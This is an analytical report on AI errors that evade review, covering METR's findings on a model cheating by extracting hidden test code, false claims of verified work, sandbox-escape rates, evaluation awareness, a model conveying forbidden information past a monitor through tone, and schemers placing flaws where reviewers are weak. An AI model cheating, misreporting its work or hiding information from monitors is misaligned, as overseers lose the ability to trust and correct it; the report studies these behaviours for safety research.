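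Grading against written criteria has a different weakness. It can favour longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 62.4 with answers averaging 3,618 characters, and GPT-6 Luna scored 61.2 with answers averaging 2,119. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which moves Terra from 1.2 points ahead of Luna to 3.1 points behind. OpenAI does not describe this evaluation as a training reward, but training on a similar score without the length correction would favour padding.

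### Passing the test without doing the task

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, because the model cheated so often. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

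METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

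In an invented example, a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the researchers discard those attempts. Eight hours would be beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

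| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Discarding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the enormous interval.

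The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in whether METR overruled the automatic result when it found cheating. In those cases, a reviewer found serious problems in work that had passed its tests. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, even in the estimate of 11.3 hours.

METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication because it contained confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

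Newer models take fewer shortcuts in their developers' tests. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Most were impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

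OpenAI ran a similar test by adding a forbidden shortcut to very difficult problems from a computer security benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use it 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, even though it solved only 1.3% of the problems properly.

### Reports that look complete

A false report can do harm even when the underlying mistake is small, because the reviewer may think there is nothing left to check. OpenAI tested for false reports with coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest answers. It counted final messages that misled the user, for instance by claiming that the model had verified its work when it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol produced such messages four times as often as Astra.

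In another test, the models were given a task that normally required a search tool, but the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this at ten times Astra's rate. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on updated versions of both tests. These comparisons don't show how often ordinary users receive false reports, because OpenAI chose difficult cases and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour.

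OpenAI also simulated more typical work, using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation the same and had each model produce a new final turn. A monitoring model then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.46%.

The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks, or about one in seven. Low-severity misbehaviour typically includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but the flags cover other problems too, so this figure is not a rate of overclaiming. More serious flags were rare, at 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

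The fall from 19.46% to 13.62% is encouraging, but the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's low-severity misbehaviour but only 56% of Astra's. Flags would then fall by 30%, as they did, even if Astra misbehaved just as often.

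Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model wrote about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement in serious cases, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

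Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Mythos 5.2 raises a similar problem because it expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any of the recent Claude models before it.

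OpenAI's test of factual accuracy uses only conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, so it has the same gap as a set of already-caught bugs. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. One measure counts any error in the new answer, so it can include mistakes the original user would have missed. But a model that had mainly stopped making the errors users notice would also do well.

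### What a penalty for cheating leaves behind

Penalizing cheating should make it less common, but the penalty only applies when something detects the cheating. Suppose a model earns a reward R for passing a test and nothing for failing. It can solve the task properly with probability h. If it cheats, it always passes, but a monitor catches it with probability d and imposes a penalty P instead of the reward. Cheating earns more on average when

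 (1 − d)R − dP > hR

If the penalty is as large as the reward, this simplifies to

 d < (1 − h)/2

On a task the model can solve 90% of the time, cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt only if the monitor catches less than 5% of it. On a task the model can solve 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 45%. Training would therefore tend to remove obvious cheating and leave cheating that is hard to detect, especially on difficult tasks. A larger penalty removes more of it, but doesn't discourage cheating that the monitor never catches.

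METR considered this danger when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because such visible misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

Astra, released about ten weeks later, fits that description. It misbehaves less in tests, more often recognises that it is being tested, and reveals less in its reasoning. These results also fit a model that simply behaves better. OpenAI built some of its tests after Astra's training had finished, which is evidence that the improvement extends beyond the situations Astra trained on. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalize the chain of thought to any significant degree, so direct penalties for incriminating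 reasoning probably don't explain why Astra reveals less.

Bug hunting in Firefox is a simpler example of how repeated checking changes the errors that remain. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had "left fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, so a better checker could apparently still find many of the bugs that earlier checks had missed.

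### The unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope or for how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

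The accounts of the decision give no rates, so we cannot tell how much of Astra's improvement was lost. They also don't establish the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks and that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

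Stronger rewards for finishing tasks could plausibly have also encouraged the model to claim that it had finished them, but nobody has established this. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI intends to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. To reward accurate reports about completed work, a grader must be able to tell them from reports that only sound accurate.

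### Research that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts review work that no set of tests could judge. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and computing resources for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

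The agents did all the engineering without human help, but reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A program can run perfectly and pass all its tests even when the study has these flaws.

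The flaws were not well hidden, however. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the experts. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing the research. The flaws look more like natural errors than errors shaped by a grader, because they remained after the AI reviewers objected to them.

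The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Even so, the study provides little evidence of how often ordinary reviewers would catch such failures, since few have spent months on the exact question a paper addresses.

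Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Selection alone would make the flaws in an accepted paper approval-shaped, whatever rewards the model had been trained on.

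Both models in the study have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by thezvi, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise where expert teams used the model for biology projects. These included references to research with only shallow relevance and exaggerated claims of novelty. A specialist can recognise these problems, but someone from another field might accept them.

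### Do these errors mislead people, and did approval cause them?

We know about almost all of these errors because somebody caught them. METR found the cheating, OpenAI's testers found the inaccurate reports, and the original researchers rejected the papers. These cases show that current models exploit checks and sometimes misdescribe their work, but not how often users believe false reports or whether people catch a smaller share of errors from one model to the next.

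The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is still more direct evidence that people miss such errors, although it used a much smaller model. Otherwise, there is only weak evidence that optimizing a model against a machine checker also makes its errors harder for people to catch. Anthropic reports that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer writing could help a reader spot a mistake, but it could also make an inaccurate report more convincing.

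The claim that training on human approval caused these errors has the least support. Rewarding a model for passing tests is enough to encourage cheating, even if no person rates the result. Human approval is a more plausible cause of false reports, since people read the reports and may reward those that sound complete. But a grading model could reward such reports too. Developers have not published a comparison of frontier models that differ only in whether they were trained on human preferences. The GPT-4o update comes closest to one, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

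Some false reports may not come from any reward. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and how often to seek reviews. They also misjudged their resources, leaving more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent even though they could check their spending at any time. An agent that loses track of its instructions and budget could also lose track of which steps it has completed, and any resulting false report would be a natural error.

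## Which kind of error would a superhuman planner's flaws resemble?

The kind of error depends on how developers train the planner and how people choose among its plans. Experiments on human reviewers have used tasks where experts or tests could determine the right answer, so none involved a planner that outperforms every expert. But we can still reason about which errors each way of making a planner removes and which it leaves.

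The table lists four cases. One of its sources, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is new to this report and compared training on results with training on approved steps.

| How the planner comes about | Errors that survive | Closest studies | How those studies could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers reward results in the world or a simulator | Grader-shaped: flaws that the measured result doesn't reflect. Also natural errors in plans that are hard to follow | Farquhar and colleagues; Kirchner and colleagues' prover trained only for correct answers; METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Flaws look too easy to find, because the researchers had a better check than the one used in training |
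| Developers reward reviewers' approval | Approval-shaped: flaws that reviewers miss or even like | Wen and colleagues; Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant | Flaws look too common, and may look too easy to find |
| Developers train without approval, and reviewers choose among many plans | Natural errors that reviewers didn't reject, which become more approval-shaped as the choice widens | Saunders and colleagues' model summaries; Khan and colleagues' selected arguments | Unselected summaries make flaws look too easy to find; assigned wrong answers make them look too common |
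| The planner pursues goals of its own | Strategic: flaws placed where they serve the goal and reviewers are weak | Planted errors, including those of Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover | Flaws look too easy to find, and their frequency is unknown |

A planner trained on today's mix of rewards would probably have grader-shaped and approval-shaped errors as well as natural ones.

### A planner rewarded for results

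Rewarding results can remove errors that human approval would leave in place. If developers reward the warehouse planner for how well its buildings perform in a simulator that includes soil data, plans with weak foundations score lower and become rarer, even though no reviewer could have seen the flaw.

The errors that remain are the ones that don't affect the measured result. If the simulation stops after five years, foundations that fail in the twelfth year don't lower the planner's score.

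In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) sees this as a general consequence of learning by trial and error. A system can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and measure which ones work, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue other goals. People would notice some of the failures and improve the measures, but eventually the system as a whole would be too complicated for them to see what the measures leave out.

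Christiano offers this as a forecast about whole societies, without experiments. One of his examples shows that rewards for results and rewards for approval can overlap. A police force could improve the public's reported sense of security by hiding its failures. That reported sense of security is a measurable result, but it consists of people's opinions, so rewarding it would leave errors shaped by human approval.

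Developers can't always wait for results, either. Carlsmith points out that it can take a long time to learn whether a business strategy made money, and each attempt yields little data. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the obstacle is more basic in research on making advanced AI safe, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how informative they are.

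One partial remedy is to check the planner's work with a measure that played no part in producing it. Anthropic did this with AI agents that looked for ways to correct faults in another model, such as deception. It scored their methods on safety benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score each one closed. The best method against deception also made the model safer in a separate audit of longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results are good evidence against a flaw that only the benchmark would miss, but not against one that the audit would miss too.

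The other evidence on this kind of planner has a similar limit. METR could recognise GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by looking beyond the automatic score, and Kirchner and colleagues knew the answer to every problem. People overseeing a superhuman planner may have no better check than the one used to train it. Kirchner and colleagues' prover also became hard to follow when it was rewarded only for its final answer, so reviewers might also struggle with a superhuman planner's natural errors.

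### Rewarding approved steps instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to stop an AI system from learning long strategies that its overseers don't understand. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximizes the expected value of

 r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, it learns to maximize

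 r₀ + a₀

where a₀ is an overseer's estimate of how much the current step will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. A step that sets up a later trick earns nothing extra when the trick succeeds, so training doesn't reinforce the combination.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It scored high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, which used the same rewards for each step, the model scored lower but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer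 so that training had something to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of human review. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

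After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning about the tiny amount left over. A reviewer who checked the summary for forbidden information would find none. The model trained with MONA did not convey the nationality in this way.

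The model still hid what it was doing when the researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. This suggests that the penalty didn't teach the model to hide its behavior. The researchers suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality. The reward for good decisions created the pressure to pass the information on, so in this case a hidden flaw developed without the monitor having to select for it.

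MONA can keep a system from learning good ideas, because overseers can't approve of a good idea that they don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn to play it. This is a serious drawback for a superhuman planner, since such moves are much of the reason to build one. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, whose failures people can usually still notice and correct.

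The errors that remain under MONA are shaped by optimizing for human approval. The method doesn't stop a system from taking a single bad step that looks good, such as flattering a user, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. If the planner submits a complete construction plan for people to approve or reject as a whole, the plan is one step and MONA offers no protection.

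Letting overseers see the results first would bring back the original problem. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the trained model again learned to convey nationality, this time through the mood of the summary. This conflicts with the remedy that Liang and colleagues tested in their online shop, where customers rated the assistant after learning the outcome. That remedy discourages a single piece of misleading advice, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use feedback before the outcome to discourage strategies that depend on several steps. They think such strategies will matter more for superhuman systems and would use other methods against misleading advice, but neither team has compared the approaches on a task where both kinds of error can occur.

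### A planner rewarded for approval

The most direct prediction about a planner trained on human approval comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who expect its mistakes to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument concerns AI systems that do safety research, and it applies most strongly to tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. It doesn't apply to every task that is hard to define. For example, few people could say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can reliably recognise one, so their approval would still teach a model to identify buses correctly.

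A large plan includes some tasks that reviewers can judge well and others that they can't. For example, reviewers may be excellent at spotting a delivery that arrives too late but poor at judging whether demand for a warehouse will last. Training a planner on their approval would improve the delivery schedule, but it would make the demand forecast sound reasonable even if the forecast was wrong.

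Carlsmith describes three ways evaluation can fail even if an AI system has no hidden goals: sycophancy, reward hacking and cluelessness. He uses "sycophancy" for any work that plays to the evaluation's biases and flaws, and "cluelessness" for cases where the evaluators have no idea what to think of the work. The three correspond roughly to approval-shaped, grader-shaped and illegible errors. Sycophancy is more dangerous than cluelessness because the reviewer feels able to judge, whereas a cautious reviewer who recognises their own cluelessness can reject the plan or ask for help.

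AI safety researchers often call work that looks good without being good "slop". A system doesn't have to be superhuman to produce it. Bowkis and colleagues say many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect errors to become harder to catch as people give AI systems tasks that are harder to check.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about human review, but he is discussing AI researchers about as good as the best human experts, and people already judge work at that level. He is much less sure about work beyond it. He suggests that a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating the details for them. Human physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory.

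The existing experiments could understate or overstate how well such a planner would hide its errors. Wen and colleagues' models were small and had little ability to predict what a reviewer would think, so a stronger planner might hide its errors better. But the reviewers in those experiments were in a hurry, while people deciding whether to build a warehouse could take weeks and hire specialists.

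A superhuman planner should also be wrong much less often, so few flawed plans might get through even if reviewers missed nearly all of them. But one bad plan could do far more damage than dozens of wrong answers to reading questions.

### A planner that offers many plans

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an arrangement in which AI models generate a variety of plans, independent critics help people compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Drexler is thinking of projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which organisations already divide among people with different skills. The planning models could be language models trained on prediction, and people would discard most of the models' output.

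A planner like this starts out with natural errors, because nobody has rewarded it for approval. Choosing among its plans then favours whatever the reviewers like. But unlike training, a single choice can't make a rare kind of plan common. If a share p of all plans have a particular flaw, the chance that the chosen plan has it is at most the chance that any of the n plans on offer has it:

 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

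The chance that at least one of n plans has a given flaw is at most n × p, where p is the chance that any one plan has it. Suppose one plan in a million contains an extraordinarily persuasive mistake. The chance of choosing such a plan from a set of 100 is then at most one in 10,000. The chance is much higher for common flaws. If 10% of plans have weak foundations, a set of 10 includes at least one of them 65% of the time, and a set of 100 almost always does. If weak foundations also make a plan the cheapest, reviewers who choose by price will usually pick a plan with that flaw.

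The formula assumes that the plans are independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that work from copies of the same AI system may share mistakes, because the copies have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on the same data. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they appear. Similarly, a planner might offer 100 different warehouse plans that all depend on the same wrong assumption about the soil, which would leave even good reviewers with no sound plan to choose.

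Drexler proposes using diverse models and critics, which can work very well if their mistakes are unrelated. Three critics that each miss 30% of flawed plans would all miss only 2.7% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 30%. Separating the planner from the critics doesn't guarantee unrelated mistakes, especially if copies of one model fill both roles.

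In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that some pressure would remain even if each part of the system behaved well, such as pressure to win a larger budget. Another replied that deception would leave a record, and people would stop using any model they caught. That would discourage the deceptions people discover, but it would also select for models whose faults nobody had found.

The advantage also disappears if developers train the next planner on the plans that people chose, because repeating that cycle has much the same effect as rewarding approval. Drexler says that badly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is a sensible rule for a reviewer, but training on it would reward good explanations whether or not the plans were sound.

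Neither of the closest studies fully matches this arrangement. Saunders and colleagues used summaries that had not been selected as the best of many, and Khan and colleagues selected among arguments for an assigned answer, not among competing answers.

### A planner with goals of its own

In the second part of his essay, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. It would then be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, the best strategy for a system that is neither is to appear to be both. Christiano thinks such systems would very plausibly arise by default, but he also gives a reason for hope. Training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough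 to profit from pretending.

A planner could also care about its score without any further aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current misbehaviour, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program or playing down problems, increasingly resembles this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why training might favour it over scheming, in which a system pursues a good score only as a means to a long-term goal. A schemer has to keep track of when good performance no longer serves that goal, and this extra reasoning may disappear if it is never needed during training.

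A planner that cares only about approval has no reason to weaken the foundations unless doing so makes the plan more attractive, whereas a schemer might weaken them even if that made the plan less attractive, provided a collapse would serve its purpose. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, and Christiano sees no clear line between a system that games its measure and one that has stopped pursuing the measure altogether.

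Planted errors are the most similar to strategic ones, because both are deliberate. But a detection rate on planted errors is usually an average over errors in different places, and a scheming planner can choose where to put its flaw. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and reviewers catch 90% of flaws in nine of them but only 10% in the tenth. If planted errors are spread evenly across the parts, reviewers will catch 82% of them. A planner that knows the reviewers' weakness will put its one flaw in the tenth part, where they have a 10% chance of catching it.

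Carlsmith makes a related point about a manager who checks an employee's code. The checks may be good enough to find innocent bugs but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. They can still be adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. Similarly, a detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. The better a planner is at constructing a convincing case, the more its reviewers need to know about how it came to make that case.

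### When reviewers know less than the planner

Chandna and colleagues' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment never saw the story. This flaw might make the experiment more relevant to superhuman planners. People who judge a superhuman plan may similarly lack the planner's data or be unable to follow its calculations, and then they too have to rely on how convincing the explanation is.

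The model in the experiment usually saw too little of the story to know the right answer, whereas a superhuman planner would have the information its reviewers lack. It could often win approval by being right, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often the planner would be wrong. When the planner did argue for a bad plan, however, it could support that plan with true and relevant facts, which are harder to challenge than invented quotations.

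Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant learned to make false claims even though it had facts that the customer lacked, so having the facts isn't enough to keep a model truthful. But the customer lacked only access to those facts, and anyone who looked at the table of features could have caught the false claims at once.

Reviewers can lack understanding as well as access to information, and the two problems have different remedies. Chandna and colleagues' models became much more accurate when given the full story, because they could read it and find the answer. Giving people every file behind a superhuman plan would help only with the parts they can understand. With the rest, they would be like the online workers given the string theory paper, who could read every page but not understand it.

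The argument is also weaker because reviewers have more options than a reward model, which has to score whatever it receives. People can demand a soil survey, pay for a trial, approve only the first stage or reject a plan because they don't understand it. If they reject everything they can't check, the planner has a reason to make its plans checkable, but they will also lose good plans that they can't check, the equivalents of Move 37. The comparison with the experiment is closest when reviewers can't easily refuse, for instance because a competitor will go ahead with a similar plan.

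### Would reviewers miss the errors anyway?

A sceptic could say that none of these distinctions matters for a superhuman planner. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano describes a future in which very few people understand the most important fields. Reviewers without that understanding might miss a natural error as easily as an approval-shaped one.

This objection can be correct for a single reviewer at a single moment. If people catch none of the errors in a plan, the detection rate is zero wherever the errors came from. But when two planners have the same detection rate, adding reviewers can catch many more errors from one than from the other. In the invented example below, one reviewer catches 10% of either planner's errors. The first planner's errors are scattered, and each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. The second planner's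 training has left mostly errors that reviewers of this kind can't see, so every reviewer catches the same 10% and misses the rest.

| Number of similar reviewers | Scattered errors caught | Errors in a shared blind spot caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

Hiring more reviewers catches most of a planner's flaws if different reviewers miss different ones, but it doesn't help with flaws that all of them miss, which only a different kind of reviewer will catch. Approval-shaped errors are more likely to fall into such a shared blind spot, because training removes the errors that any of the raters tend to notice.

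However, reviewers can share a blind spot for natural errors too. If nobody understands the planner's mathematics, 20 mathematicians may all miss the same natural error. This part of the reply works only where reviewers understand enough for their chances of noticing an error to vary. If they don't understand the field at all, the sceptic is right that adding similar people is useless, whatever the source of the error.

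Knowing which kind of error a planner makes is of limited help in deciding where to look for flaws. Approval-shaped errors should cluster where reviewers are weak, but so should natural errors that get through review. Suppose 100 plans contain 10 natural scheduling errors and 10 natural errors in the foundations, and reviewers catch 80% of the scheduling errors and 10% of the foundation errors. They miss two scheduling errors and nine foundation errors, so 82% of the errors that get through concern the foundations, even though the planner was equally bad at both. It makes sense to have a soil engineer check the foundations whichever kind of error the planner makes.

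Once the soil engineer joins the reviewers, the team will catch natural errors in the foundations more often, and the planner's other natural errors will stay as they were. But if developers keep training the planner on the new team's approval, errors in the foundations will become rarer, while the planner may come to favour plans with some other attractive flaw that neither the engineer nor the original reviewers can see. The team would have to keep looking for its own next weakness. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

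The source of the errors also affects how much people can learn from easier tasks. For work that is too hard to check directly, Carlsmith suggests testing how well an AI system generalizes from easier work. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train the system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. He notes that this fails with a schemer, which could choose to behave well only on the levels people can check.

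It can also fail with a planner trained on approval, even one with no hidden goals. On levels 1 and 2, reviewers recognise the right answer, so the planner pleases them by being right. On level 3, an answer can please reviewers without being right, and the earlier results wouldn't show whether the planner had learned to please reviewers or to be right. Level 3 could still be too difficult for a planner never trained on approval, but that planner would not have been rewarded for pleasing reviewers instead of being right.
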